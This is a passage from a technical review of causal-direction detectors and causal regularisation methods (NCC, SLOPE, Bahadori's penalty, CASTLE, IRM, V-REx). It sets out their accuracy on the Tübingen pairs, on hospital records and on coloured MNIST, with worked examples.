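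The paper puts the probability of getting 20 out of 20 by chance at 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. This figure assumes the classes are independent, but they all share the same 512 features and many of the same photographs, so the evidence is weaker than the figure suggests. The result is still hard to dismiss as luck, particularly for a detector that was trained on abstract curves and had never processed an image.

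It is less clear that the detector found causal direction. The class score is computed from the features, so every feature literally influences the score, even those NCC rated anticausal. The causal interpretation depends on the feature values and the class score both being good proxies for things in the scene. Features that respond to objects may also have differently shaped distributions from features that respond to backgrounds, and the comparison with correlation does not rule out that NCC was responding to this difference for reasons unrelated to causation.

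Lopez-Paz and colleagues suggest that anticausal features could help locate objects regardless of their surroundings. They did not train a classifier that used the causal ratings, so the experiment gives no evidence that the ratings improve accuracy, either on ordinary photographs or on photographs of objects in unusual surroundings, such as cows at the beach.

### Current accuracy on real pairs

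The Tübingen collection has grown to 108 pairs, drawn from 37 domains, and remains the usual real-world test. Published accuracies on it are hard to compare because researchers use different subsets and let their methods skip different pairs. *One Ruler* (Stienstra, 2026) reran several detectors on nearly the same pairs, required an answer for every pair, and allowed no tuning. SLOPE, which picks the direction that gives the shorter description of the data, scored 77.2%. Its published accuracy of 82.4% excluded the pairs it had skipped.

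Stienstra's own baseline, which has no trained parts, got 74.7%. It sorts the values of Y by X, takes the differences between neighbours and compresses the result with a standard file compressor. It then does the same with X and Y swapped and, after adjusting for how well each column compresses alone, picks the direction that gives the smaller file.

SynthNN, introduced by Brogueira and Figueiredo in *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025), is a more direct successor to NCC. It converts each scatterplot into a picture and classifies it with an image network trained only on synthetic pairs. *Identification of Bivariate Causal Directionality Based on Anticipated Asymmetric Geometries* (2026) cites an accuracy of 63 ± 10% for the additive-noise method, taken from a 2016 benchmark study. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) reports by far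 the highest figure. Its method trains one network to predict Y from X and another to predict X from Y, and takes the direction that trains faster as the causal one.

| Detector | What it compares | Accuracy on the Tübingen pairs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence time | Training speed | 96% | *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* |
| SLOPE | Length of description | 77.2% | Stienstra |
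| Sorted compression | Size of compressed file | 74.7% | Stienstra |
| RECI | Regression error | 70.7% | Stienstra |
| SynthNN | Learned from synthetic pairs | 67.0% | Brogueira and Figueiredo |
| IGCI | Density and slope | 66.1% | Stienstra |
| Additive noise | Independence of residuals | 63% | *Identification of Bivariate Causal Directionality Based on Anticipated Asymmetric Geometries* |

Apart from the 96%, these figures are no better than what NCC achieved in 2016. SynthNN's 67.0% is an average of widely varying results from networks that differ only in their random starting weights, whereas NCC's 79% came from one selected network. Brogueira and Figueiredo also adjusted their synthetic data until nine existing methods scored about as well on it as on the Tübingen pairs, so SynthNN had some indirect help from the test set. A similar network trained directly on Tübingen pairs had reached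 73.3%.

The convergence-time result is far enough above the others to warrant scrutiny. Always answering that the first column is the cause would be right for 72.2% of the 108 pairs. A detector cannot benefit from this imbalance if its answer flips when the columns are swapped, as NCC's does. The convergence-time method is also known to fail when Y is a symmetric function of X, such as its square, and X is spread evenly around zero, because the best prediction of X from Y is then always zero. In the paper's experiment on such a case, the network for the wrong direction converged in 8 to 25 steps, while the one for the true direction needed 1,000. Stienstra's comparison did not include this method.

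Small differences lower in the table mean little. The 95% interval for the compression baseline runs from 63% to 85%, and its score falls to 66.7% without the collection's official weights. Implementation matters even more. Brogueira and Figueiredo measured only 39.7% for the additive-noise method after substituting a faster independence test.

Detectors are more accurate when they are allowed to abstain, though they can abstain very often. Stienstra's baseline was right 88.4% of the time on the half of the pairs where its confidence was highest. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) used a significance test on 98 pairs, and the test was inconclusive for more than 60 of them. It was right about 70% of the time on the rest.

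Accuracy also depends on the quantity and type of data. The compression baseline was at chance with 30 points per pair and reached only 55–61% with up to 250, but it reached 76.7% on the same pairs when it used all the points. It was right on 42% of the pairs in which one of the variables had only 15 to 50 distinct values, and these made up a third of all pairs.

### When real mechanisms differ from the assumed ones

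A detector may do much worse than chance on an unfamiliar mechanism. *Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference* (2026) compares published results on families of 100 synthetic pairs. RESIT is an additive-noise method, and QCCD compares quantiles of the two variables.

| How the generator produces the effect | RESIT | QCCD |
|---|---|---|
| Curve plus constant noise | 100% | 100% |
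| Curve plus noise that varies with the cause | 60% | 100% |
| S-shaped curve plus noise that varies with the cause | 3% | 96% |
| Cause multiplied by uniform noise | 5% | 99% |
| General simulated pairs | 78% | 62% |

Where RESIT scores 3%, it almost always picks the wrong direction, so a training penalty built on it would push a model towards the features the model is supposed to avoid. QCCD performs well on all four simple families but does worse than RESIT on the general pairs. There is no way to tell from a real dataset which row applies.

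Learned detectors have the same weakness, but it comes from their training data rather than a formula. Montagna and colleagues studied CSIvA, a transformer that reads a dataset and outputs a causal graph. They trained it on 15,000 synthetic two-variable datasets of 1,500 points each. Its error rate was usually close to zero on new data from the same family, but it did no better than chance on a type of mechanism missing from training.

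Broader training reduced the error considerably. A network trained on several types of mechanism had an error of about 0.2 on both linear and curved relations, compared with about 0.5 for a network trained only on the wrong type. Training on six types of noise brought the error below 0.1 for nearly all of them. On linear relations with normal noise, every version stayed at chance because the data contain no information about causal direction.

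In the Gumbel example, Montagna and colleagues trained one network only on the linear model and another only on the reversed, curved model. Each learned to give the right direction for its own data, but a third network, trained on an equal mix of the two, was right half the time. The first two networks succeeded because the choice of training data supplied the assumption that made the direction identifiable. This contradicts the hope expressed in the 2015 paper that learning from examples would greatly reduce the need to work out such assumptions in advance.

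Recent pretrained models go beyond pairs and output a whole graph for a table of many variables. TabCausal (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is trained on a very wide range of simulated graphs, mechanisms, types of noise and sample sizes. Its layers alternate between comparing columns and comparing rows, and it then assigns a probability to every possible arrow. Li and colleagues score graphs by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the true arrows and adds few false ones.

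| Data | F1, observations only | F1, with some interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated tables | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Real tables | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The real tables differ from the simulated ones in more than difficulty, so mismatched mechanisms may not explain the whole drop. Still, an F1 of 0.32 is low, and GIES, an older search method, scored 0.29 on the same observational data. Data from interventions helped considerably. Li and colleagues could not test three other recent models, BCNP, Arrow and CauScale, because their trained weights were not public.

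Causal foundation models sound similar to detectors of causal direction, but they estimate how large an effect is once the user has named the treatment and the outcome (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, *Causal Foundation Models*, 2026).

### Pairs with a hidden common cause

Most detectors assume that one variable causes the other. For a confounded pair, such as the scanner mark and the disease in the lung example, either direction would be wrong. NCC's training data included no such pairs. The variant for images can output one half, which favors neither direction, but it learned to do so from shuffled pairs, whose variables are unrelated, while confounded variables can be strongly related. Lopez-Paz and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control over confounding in the photographs.

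Stienstra simulated 500 direct pairs, in which X caused Y, and 500 confounded pairs, in which a hidden variable caused both. The compression baseline was right on 88.6% of the direct pairs. It was at chance on the confounded pairs, but its scores there were much weaker, with a median size of 0.013 compared with 0.082 for the direct pairs. Of the quarter of pairs with the strongest scores, 96% were direct. A user could therefore avoid most of the confounded pairs by discarding weak scores, at least when the real data resemble the simulation.

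On the same pairs, however, SLOPE's confidence was slightly higher for the confounded ones, so discarding its low-confidence scores would have made the results worse.

A detector can also be trained to give confounding as an answer. In the 2015 paper, Lopez-Paz and colleagues trained their classifier to separate confounded pairs from causal ones, using labelled competition data that was mostly artificial, and it was right 80% of the time. TabCausal's design does not address hidden confounding.

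### Asking a language model

A language model can propose a causal direction from the variables' names alone. It needs no assumptions about noise or the shape of the relationship, because its training text already describes relationships such as the effect of altitude on temperature. However, it is hard to tell whether the model is using this general knowledge or has memorized the benchmark.

Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues tested this on whole graphs in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025). Given only the name of a benchmark and its list of variables, GPT-4 reproduced every arrow in three small, widely used graphs. It scored zero on the same test with four graphs from papers published after its training data ended.

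This affects accuracy on the actual task. A method that asks a language model to build the graph step by step had an F1 of 0.93 on Asia, a well-known medical graph from the benchmarks. On a new graph about Alzheimer's disease, with 11 variables and 19 arrows, it scored 0.54. Some of the error may lie in the reference graph, because the five experts consulted disagreed substantially and an arrow was included if two of them agreed on it. Using the language model's graph as a starting point for a method that tests independence in the data raised the score to 0.67.

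*DMCD* (2026) describes a method that combines a language model's reading of variable descriptions with statistical tests, and reports no evidence that memorised graphs were responsible for the method's good performance. The checks included asking the model to complete sentences from the benchmark papers and identify the datasets, and running the method with neutral variable names.

For medical records and other tables with meaningful columns, combining a language model with data looks more promising than a direction detector alone. The combination does not help with the 512 features of an image network, because they lack the names or descriptions a language model needs.

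## Using a direction detector as a regulariser

Lopez-Paz suggested that a direction detector could guide training, but he did not build a penalty based on one. Bahadori, Chalupka and colleagues built an early working version a year later in *Causal Regularization* (2017). They predicted illness from hospital records and wanted a model that was as accurate as an ordinary one but placed its largest weights on plausible causes, since a doctor might be able to change these.

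### Weighting the penalty by causal scores

Their training loss for a linear model is

average prediction loss + λ · Σᵢ cᵢ|wᵢ|

Here wᵢ is the weight on feature i, cᵢ is the detector's probability that feature i does not cause the target, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If every cᵢ equals 1, this is the ordinary L1 penalty, or lasso, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Lower values of cᵢ shrink the penalty on a feature, and it disappears when cᵢ is 0. A feature with cᵢ = 1 gets the full penalty, so it keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty.

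The detector has to separate causes from everything else, so choosing between two directions, as NCC does, is not enough. Two diagnosis codes can correlate because diabetes leads to both. Even if the records include diabetes, the detector takes only one feature and the target as input at a time, so every other column acts as a hidden variable. Any confounded feature misclassified as a cause would not be penalised. Bahadori and colleagues therefore trained the detector to tell causes from non-causes, using synthetic pairs generated from ten causal structures, including confounded ones. They drew the synthetic features from distributions suited to counts because their real features counted how often a code appeared in a patient's record.

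The soft penalty treats features with similar probabilities of being causes almost identically, so the prediction loss determines which of them the model relies on. A simpler procedure would train an ordinary model on only the features to which the detector assigns a probability above 0.5. If two features had probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, this cut-off would keep the first and drop the second, even though the difference is well within the detector's error and the second may predict much better in combination with other features.

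In *Causal Effect Regularization*, Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023) also argue for soft penalties. Their method estimates how much each attribute changes the label, then trains the classifier so that changing the attribute changes the classifier's output by the estimated amount. In a simplified linear form, the penalty on each weight is inversely proportional to the size of the estimated effect. They proved that in a simple classification problem this form selects the right classifier as long as the estimates rank the causal attributes above the spurious ones, even if the sizes are wrong.

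### A worked example with two features

Bahadori and colleagues analysed a squared version of their penalty, Σ cᵢwᵢ², for two uncorrelated features with variance 1. X1 causes the target. X2 does not, but a hidden confounder makes it predictive. The detector has error ε, meaning that it gives X1 a probability 1 − ε of being a cause and X2 a probability ε. The penalty divides each ordinary regression coefficient by 1 + λcᵢ. If these coefficients are 1 for X1 and 1.2 for X2, the weights become

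```
weight of X1 = 1   / (1 + λε)
weight of X2 = 1.2 / (1 + λ(1 − ε))
```

Without a penalty, the confounded feature has the larger weight. With λ = 1 and ε = 0.21, about NCC's error rate on the Tübingen pairs, the causal feature's weight is 1/1.21 ≈ 0.83 and the confounded feature's is 1.2/1.79 ≈ 0.67. With an uninformative detector (ε = 0.5), the weights are 0.67 and 0.80, so the confounded feature still has the larger weight.

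The order flips only if ε is below 0.8/2.2, or about 0.36. A detector with ε = 0.4 ranks the features correctly but still leaves the confounded one ahead, 0.75 to 0.71. Raising λ raises the limit on ε, but never above about 0.45. If λ is below 0.2, even a perfect detector does not flip the order.

The theorem also covers random variation in the estimates. With 100 examples and a noise variance of 1, its formula gives a 94% probability that the causal weight comes out larger when ε = 0.21, compared with 8% under an ordinary squared penalty.

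The theorem concerns only the order of the weights, but the same example can show how the penalty affects prediction. The last two columns below give how much each model's squared error exceeds that of the best linear predictor, first in the training environment and then in an environment where X2 is no longer related to the target.

| Detector (λ = 1) | Weight of X1 | Weight of X2 | Added error, training | Added error, link lost |
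|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.44 |
| Uninformative, ε = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| ε = 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Perfect, ε = 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Much of the protection comes from shrinkage alone. Even the uninformative detector cuts the error from 1.44 to 0.75, because shrinking every weight also shrinks the spurious one.

### Results on hospital records

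Bahadori and colleagues tested the L1 version on two sets of records. The first, from the health provider Sutter Health, covered 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 who did not, with 17,081 codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. The second was MIMIC III, a public collection of intensive-care records, where the task was to predict death for 46,520 patients. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it.

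| Method | Heart failure, AUC | Heart failure, F1 | MIMIC III, AUC | MIMIC III, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal penalty | 0.829 | 0.415 | 0.977 | 0.787 |
| Plain L1 penalty | 0.829 | 0.411 | 0.977 | 0.787 |
| Selection, then L1 | 0.728 | 0.269 | 0.952 | 0.675 |

The causal penalty did not reduce accuracy, while selecting features first reduced it considerably. To judge the features, the team merged the 100 most influential factors from each heart-failure model into one list, and a clinician labelled each factor causal, possibly causal or not causal without knowing which model had chosen it. The causal penalty's factors had the highest average rating, ahead of those from both two-step selection and plain L1. This is encouraging, though it rests on one person's judgement about one disease.

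The team split the patients at random into training, validation and test sets, so these tests were in-distribution. They show that using the penalty led to more plausible features without reducing accuracy, but they don't measure OOD accuracy. Bahadori and colleagues also found that accuracy changed less with λ under their penalty than under plain L1, and suggested that the invariance of causal models might partly explain this. A simpler explanation, which they also give, is that features with near-zero scores are hardly penalised at any λ.

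The penalised model also kept some features that its detector scored as unlikely causes. Edema, the swelling that heart failure often produces, had a 0.3% probability of being a cause but still received one of the 30 largest weights. A change in how doctors record swelling could therefore affect the predictions. The detector's scores had a rank correlation of 0.67 with mutual information, an ordinary measure of association that ignores causal direction. Bahadori and colleagues saw this correlation as a safeguard for accuracy, but it also means that the penalty partly favours features because they are predictive.

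### Penalising hidden units

Bahadori and colleagues also built a version for neural networks, closer to the original proposal, in which the detector scores hidden units instead of input features.

1. The network turns each patient's codes into a set of hidden units, and a final linear layer predicts the outcome from them.
2. A detector modelled on NCC, whose own weights stay fixed, takes the units' values and the outcomes for a batch of 200 patients and computes a score for each unit.
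3. That score multiplies the L1 penalty on the unit's weight in the final layer.
4. Because the detector is differentiable, training can change the units themselves as well as their final weights.

An ordinary L1 penalty on the earlier layers limits each unit to a few codes, so a doctor can read the unit as a combination of conditions that might jointly cause heart failure. One combination was a tear in the aorta, burns on the trunk and abdominal pain. A clinician rated 30 combinations from this network and 30 from a network without the causal penalty. The causal penalty raised the average rating by up to 20%.

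This version's detector was trained only on causal and anticausal pairs, without the confounded cases that Bahadori and colleagues considered necessary for the linear model. Because detectors infer direction from the shape of a distribution, training can also lower a unit's penalty by reshaping the distribution of its values without changing which codes the unit depends on. The clinician's ratings don't rule this out.

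### Learning a causal graph as part of training

Kyono, Zhang and van der Schaar (2020), in *CASTLE*, replaced the separate detector with a causal graph that the network learns while it learns to predict. The network has one sub-network for each variable, including the target, and each predicts its variable from all the others. The strength of the input weights from variable k into the sub-network for variable j measures the arrow from k to j. These strengths form a matrix M, and the loss is

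prediction loss + λ · (reconstruction loss + loop penalty + β · L1 penalty)

The reconstruction loss measures how well the sub-networks predict their variables, and the L1 penalty removes weak arrows. With d features, the loop penalty is

(trace(exp(M∘M)) − d − 1)²

where ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The trace adds up loops of every length, and it equals d + 1 exactly when the graph has none.

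CASTLE is designed to improve accuracy on new data from the same distribution, and its experiments test only that. In the main comparison on 12 real datasets, it had the best score on 11 and came within 0.002 of the best on the twelfth, though several of its leads were tiny. The method doesn't guarantee that the network will rely on causal features. Kyono and colleagues acknowledge that if an effect of the target predicts it much more easily than the target's causes do, the network will use that effect. They also say that the method does not directly apply to image networks, where causal relations between the inputs are unclear or absent.

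### Penalising attributions to non-causal features

Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-CaRe*, estimate the graph before training. They use FCI, an established algorithm that infers causal relations from tests of conditional independence and allows for hidden variables. From its graph they set Aⱼ to 1 for each feature the model may use freely and 0 for the rest. The penalty is

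λ · average over examples of Σⱼ (1 − Aⱼ) · |xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ|

Multiplying a feature's value by the slope of the output f with respect to that feature estimates how much the feature contributes to a prediction. Because the penalty acts on contributions instead of weights, it works with any differentiable model.

Unlike the work described so far, Adaptive-CaRe includes a test under distribution shift, although a simulated one. The data have two causes that interact, a symptom, an irrelevant feature and a spurious feature. The spurious feature predicts the target in training and becomes pure noise in the new environment. Bhasker and colleagues report median F1 scores over three simulated datasets:

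| Model | F1, training | F1, new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Neural network with weight decay | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Neural network with Adaptive-CaRe | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression on selected causal features | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| CASTLE | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The penalty roughly halved the shift gap, but only by lowering the training score. The penalised network did no better than the plain one in the new environment.

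This may be partly because Adaptive-CaRe suppressed the symptom along with the spurious feature, whereas the stable blanket would have kept the symptom. The symptom is anticausal but reliable. In both environments, its values centre on 2 for ill patients and −2 for healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Checking whether the value is positive would be right for about 98% of patients even after the shift.

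### Encoding effects that experts already know

When the direction of an effect is known, a gradient penalty can encode it without a detector. *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) lets an expert state the shape of a feature's effect, for example zero, steadily increasing or U-shaped. The penalty compares the slope of the network's output with the slope of that shape at every training example. A zero effect requires the output to stay flat as the feature changes, which could stop a model that predicts reoffending from using race directly.

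On ordinary test data, the penalty reduced accuracy from 88.2% to 85.3% for Boston house prices and from 88.1% to 87.3% for cars' fuel economy. The fuel-economy model was more accurate than ERM under strong input noise (79.7% compared with 68.4%) but slightly less accurate under weak noise. In a simulation with test inputs outside the training range, the penalty reduced the mean squared error from 0.094 to 0.073. The expert's shape in that simulation matched the formula that generated the data, so the gain shows that the penalty can help when the expert is right. Kancheti and colleagues assume that the expert is right and leave checking this to future work.

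### Stronger ordinary penalties under confounding

Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, shares a title with Bahadori and colleagues but makes a different argument, and Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, use the term for yet another method, which compares two environments. Janzing argues that ordinary penalties can themselves reduce confounding. Suppose the target is Xa + E, where a contains the causal coefficients and E is everything else that influences the target. Least squares then gives

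a + (covariance of X)⁻¹ · (covariance of X with E)

In a small sample without confounding, the second term is non-zero because X and E correlate by chance, which causes overfitting. With unlimited data and a hidden confounder, the correlation is real, so the second term remains. Janzing showed that if many hidden sources mix at random into the features and the target, the two error terms have the same distribution. Under that assumption, a penalty that reduces overfitting reduces confounding in the same way, so it is worth keeping even with unlimited data.

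Janzing chooses λ by estimating the strength of the confounding from the direction of the coefficient vector, which leans towards low-variance combinations of features when confounding is strong. The method then raises λ until the vector's length matches the estimated length of its causal part. Cross-validation cannot choose λ to correct for confounding because the held-out data contain the same confounding.

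In simulations with 30 features and 1,000 examples, Janzing counted a run as successful if the result was clearly closer to the true coefficients than both the unpenalised estimate and a vector of zeros. With a squared penalty, the method succeeded in 69% of runs, compared with 8% for cross-validation. In a dataset on the taste of red wine, leaving out alcohol created strong confounding, and the remaining coefficients had a relative error of about 0.8. The method reduced this error to 0.45 with a squared penalty and 0.35 with an L1 penalty.

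Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, later proved for a linear model that, under independent mechanisms, the best penalty for causal learning is always stronger than the best one for ordinary prediction. They also found that it is weaker when confounding hides part of an effect. For example, if the causal coefficients are twice the observed ones, shrinking the estimates makes them worse. If confounding is strong enough that the observed and causal coefficients point in unrelated or opposing directions, the best penalty is infinite, and learning from the observational data does harm.

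An ordinary penalty also does not distinguish causal features from confounded ones. In the two-feature example, the best uniform shrinkage, which multiplies both coefficients by 0.41, reduces the added error to 0.59 after the link is lost. The detector with ε = 0.21 reduced it to 0.48. Janzing asks readers not to repeat the argument without its strong assumptions about how confounding arises.

### Failures and their warning signs

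- Detector errors show up as scores that contradict established knowledge. In the heart-failure data, aortic valve disorders, which can lead to heart failure, had a 0.1% probability of being a cause, while shortness of breath, a common symptom, had 55%. It is worth checking a few features whose role is known before training. Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, measured the damage from bad scores in a similar weighted lasso, with a language model rating each feature's relevance. In simulations with low-quality ratings, its estimation error was up to 1.64 times that of the plain lasso, even though cross-validation could have turned the ratings off. Their Bayesian alternative starts with a 50% probability that the ratings should have no influence and updates it from the data. With random ratings, it did about as well as the same model without them.

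- Proxies of causes often appear as important features that could not plausibly influence the target. Adaptive-CaRe deliberately keeps features that share a hidden cause with the target, so in the lung example it would keep the scanner mark. When it predicted deaths in hospital, one of its main features was how long a patient had been in hospital on joining the study. Bhasker and colleagues consider this a robust proxy for severity, but its meaning would change if the study began enrolling patients earlier.

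- Unobserved causes can leave a model with a small shift gap and poor accuracy everywhere. The weight on a true cause may also change when the model is refitted elsewhere, as with smoking in the lung example.

- Too large a λ makes accuracy fall even on data like the training data. In a simulated patient-monitoring task with 100 examples, Adaptive-CaRe had an F1 of 0.56 with λ = 1 and 0.67 with λ = 0.01, compared with 0.70 for a network with weight decay and early stopping. Choosing λ to minimise the shift gap encourages this mistake because the gap also narrows when the training score falls. Validation data from the training environment tend to favour too small a λ, since the penalty has little to gain there, so a held-out environment is a better guide.

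## Regularisers that compare several training environments

The second family of methods compares training environments, such as two hospitals, to find which features relate to the target differently between them. If the scanner mark predicts the disease well in one hospital and badly in the other, a training method can reduce the model's reliance on it without working out what causes what. These methods therefore need no direction detector, but they do need each training example to be labelled with its environment. They keep only the features that relate to the target in the same way in every environment.

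### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed the method on which most of the others build. They assume that some set of features, S*, satisfies

Y = μ + Xγ + ε

in every environment. The coefficients γ are non-zero only for features in S*, and the noise ε is independent of those features and has the same distribution everywhere. The features themselves may change in any way. In a linear causal model, the target's direct causes form such a set as long as no environment intervenes on the target. The method has three steps:

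1. For every subset of the features, including the empty one, test whether a regression on that subset has the same coefficients and the same residual variance in every environment.
2. Discard each subset that fails the test at significance level α.
3. Return the features that all the remaining subsets share.

With probability at least 1 − α, every feature the method returns belongs to S*. This is because the test wrongly rejects S* with probability at most α, and whenever S* is not rejected, it is one of the intersected subsets, so the intersection contains only features in S*. The guarantee holds even when the environments barely differ, but the method then usually returns no features.

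Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in the knockout experiments than in ordinary samples, so the empty set of predictors failed the test. After they accounted for a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, which makes the second gene a plausible cause of the first gene's activity.

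The earlier two-feature example, with Y := X1 + U and X2 := sY + V, shows how the method can fail to produce a result. Suppose s is 1 in the first training environment and 0.5 in the second.

| Features | Coefficients, s = 1 | Coefficients, s = 0.5 | Residual variances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 and 2 | passes |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | passes |
| X2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 and 1.33 | fails |
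| X1 and X2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.8 | fails |

The empty set passes because Y has the same distribution in both environments. This set shares no features with {X1}. If the variance of X1 were 2 in the second environment, the variance of Y there would rise from 2 to 3, so the empty set would fail and the method would return X1.

Later methods have extended the test to more kinds of target and reduced the computation it needs, though neither of the two described here suits pixel inputs. Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2023), in *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types*, extended the test to yes/no outcomes, counts and survival times. They fit a suitable model, such as logistic regression, and check whether the model's errors correlate with the part of the environment label that the same features cannot predict. Godon, Bauvin and colleagues (2023),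 in *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines*, avoid the full search when building classifiers that join simple rules with "and" or "or". They test each rule as they add it, so the running time grows only polynomially.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the search over subsets with a representation that the network learns. They split the model into a part Φ, which turns the input into features, and a part w, which turns those features into a prediction. With R_e for the average loss in environment e, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is the problem

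```
minimise over Φ and w:   Σₑ R_e(w∘Φ)
subject to:              w minimises R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all w̄, in every e
```

The constraint means that no environment would have a lower loss with its own final layer. Suppose that 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another. If Φ encodes the grass, the best final layer for the second country gives grass more weight than the best one for the first, so the constraint fails. If Φ encodes only the cow's shape, the same final layer can be best for both countries.

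Checking the constraint means solving a separate training problem for each environment, which makes this a hard two-level problem. Measuring the distance between each environment's best final weights doesn't work as a shortcut, because as Φ shrinks a spurious feature towards zero, the best weight on it grows to compensate. The distance then jumps at the point where the feature disappears.

Arjovsky and colleagues instead fix w at the number 1, treat Φ as the whole predictor, and minimise

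Σₑ [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

IRMv1, the practical version of invariant risk minimisation, penalises the squared derivative of each environment's loss with respect to a scale factor on the predictions. This derivative measures whether scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the loss in that environment. Squaring a derivative from one small batch would overestimate the penalty, so the implementation multiplies the derivatives from two separate batches.

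For squared error, the derivative is −2·E[f(Y − f)], where f is the prediction. In the two-feature example, the predictor (X1 + X2)/2 is the best fit at s = 1, so its penalty there is 0. At s = 0.5, E[fY] is 1 and E[f²] is 0.875, so the derivative is −0.25 and the penalty is 0.0625. The causal predictor X1 has a penalty of 0 in both environments, but its total error is 2, compared with 0.5 + 0.875 = 1.375 for the mixed predictor. The causal predictor therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective only when λ exceeds 10.

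The predictor (2/3)·X2 also has zero penalty, because X2 alone has a coefficient of 0.67 in both environments (see the table above). Its errors are 2/3 and 4/3, which add up to 2, the same total as for the causal predictor. The IRM objective is therefore equal for the two predictors on these data, although the error of (2/3)·X2 rises to 6 if s becomes −1.

With a third environment that has a different value of s, no linear predictor that gives X2 any weight can have zero penalty in all three. The penalty for such a predictor is zero only when s solves a quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions.

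### Risk extrapolation

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, compare the losses themselves. Their simpler version, V-REx, penalises the variance of the environment losses:

average of R_e + β · variance of R_e

In the example, the mixed predictor has an average error of 0.6875 and a variance of about 0.035, while the causal predictor has an average error of 1 and a variance of 0. The causal predictor therefore has the lower penalised loss only when β exceeds about 8.9. The paper's formula adds the losses instead of averaging them, which doubles this threshold to 17.8.

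Risk extrapolation gets its name from a second version of the method, which treats the differences between training environments as a sign that larger differences of the same kind could occur. Group distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst loss over all mixtures of the training environments. Risk extrapolation also allows negative weights in the mixture. Giving the second environment a weight of 2 and the first a weight of −1 gives the mixed predictor an error of 2 × 0.875 − 0.5 = 1.25, which is worse than the causal predictor's 1. The mixed predictor's actual error at s = 0 is 1.5, so in this case the extrapolation correctly ranks it below the causal predictor.

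Two environments are too few for this penalty as well. The predictor X1 + (2/3)·X2 has an error of exactly 1 at both s = 1 and s = 0.5, but 3.67 at s = −1. Krueger and colleagues prove that equal losses identify the causal coefficients in a linear model if the environments include three distinct interventions on each feature. Their proof also relies on the fact that a quadratic has at most two solutions.

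V-REx also assumes that the features include all the target's causes and that the noise in the target has the same variance in every environment. The second assumption matters in practice. Suppose the noise U has variance 1 in one hospital and 2 in another, perhaps because the second records diagnoses less carefully. The causal predictor then has mean squared errors of 1 and 2, and V-REx penalises it for a difference that no predictor could remove. The IRM penalty stays at zero, because rescaling the predictions would not reduce the error in either hospital.

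### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on an artificial task built from MNIST's handwritten digits. They generated each example as follows:

1. Give the image a preliminary label of 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
3. Choose a colour, red or green, that matches the final label except with probability p.
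4. Set p to 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

The digit's shape is a causal feature here, and its colour is anticausal. Because of the label noise, shape predicts the label only 75% of the time, while colour predicts it 80% or 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. Krueger and colleagues later ran their own methods on the same task.

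| Model | Accuracy, training | Accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Group robust optimisation | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM and V-REx came within about six percentage points of the accuracy of a model trained without colour, using only the difference in how often colour matched the label in the two training environments (80% and 90%). Group robust optimisation failed because colour predicts the label better than shape does in both environments, and therefore in every mixture of them.

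The result depends heavily on how the penalty's strength is chosen. Krueger and colleagues mark some of the results in their table as tuned on the test environment. They also ran V-REx on the version of this task in DomainBed, a benchmark suite for generalisation to new environments, and chose the settings using validation data from the training environments. V-REx then scored 52.1%, against published scores of 51.8% for IRM and 52.0% for ERM. These scores are not comparable with those in the table, because DomainBed averages results across different held-out environments, but V-REx's advantage over ERM had disappeared. As with the detector-based penalties, tuning on validation data from the training environments selects too weak a penalty.

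Krueger and colleagues made versions in which the training environments also differed in their mix of classes, digits or shades. V-REx did better than IRM on all of them, but both methods were fragile when the imbalance was strong. Across 340 random settings for each level of imbalance, IRM never beat chance at the most severe levels, and V-REx did so in only 2% to 24% of trials, depending on the type of imbalance.

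### More spurious features than environments

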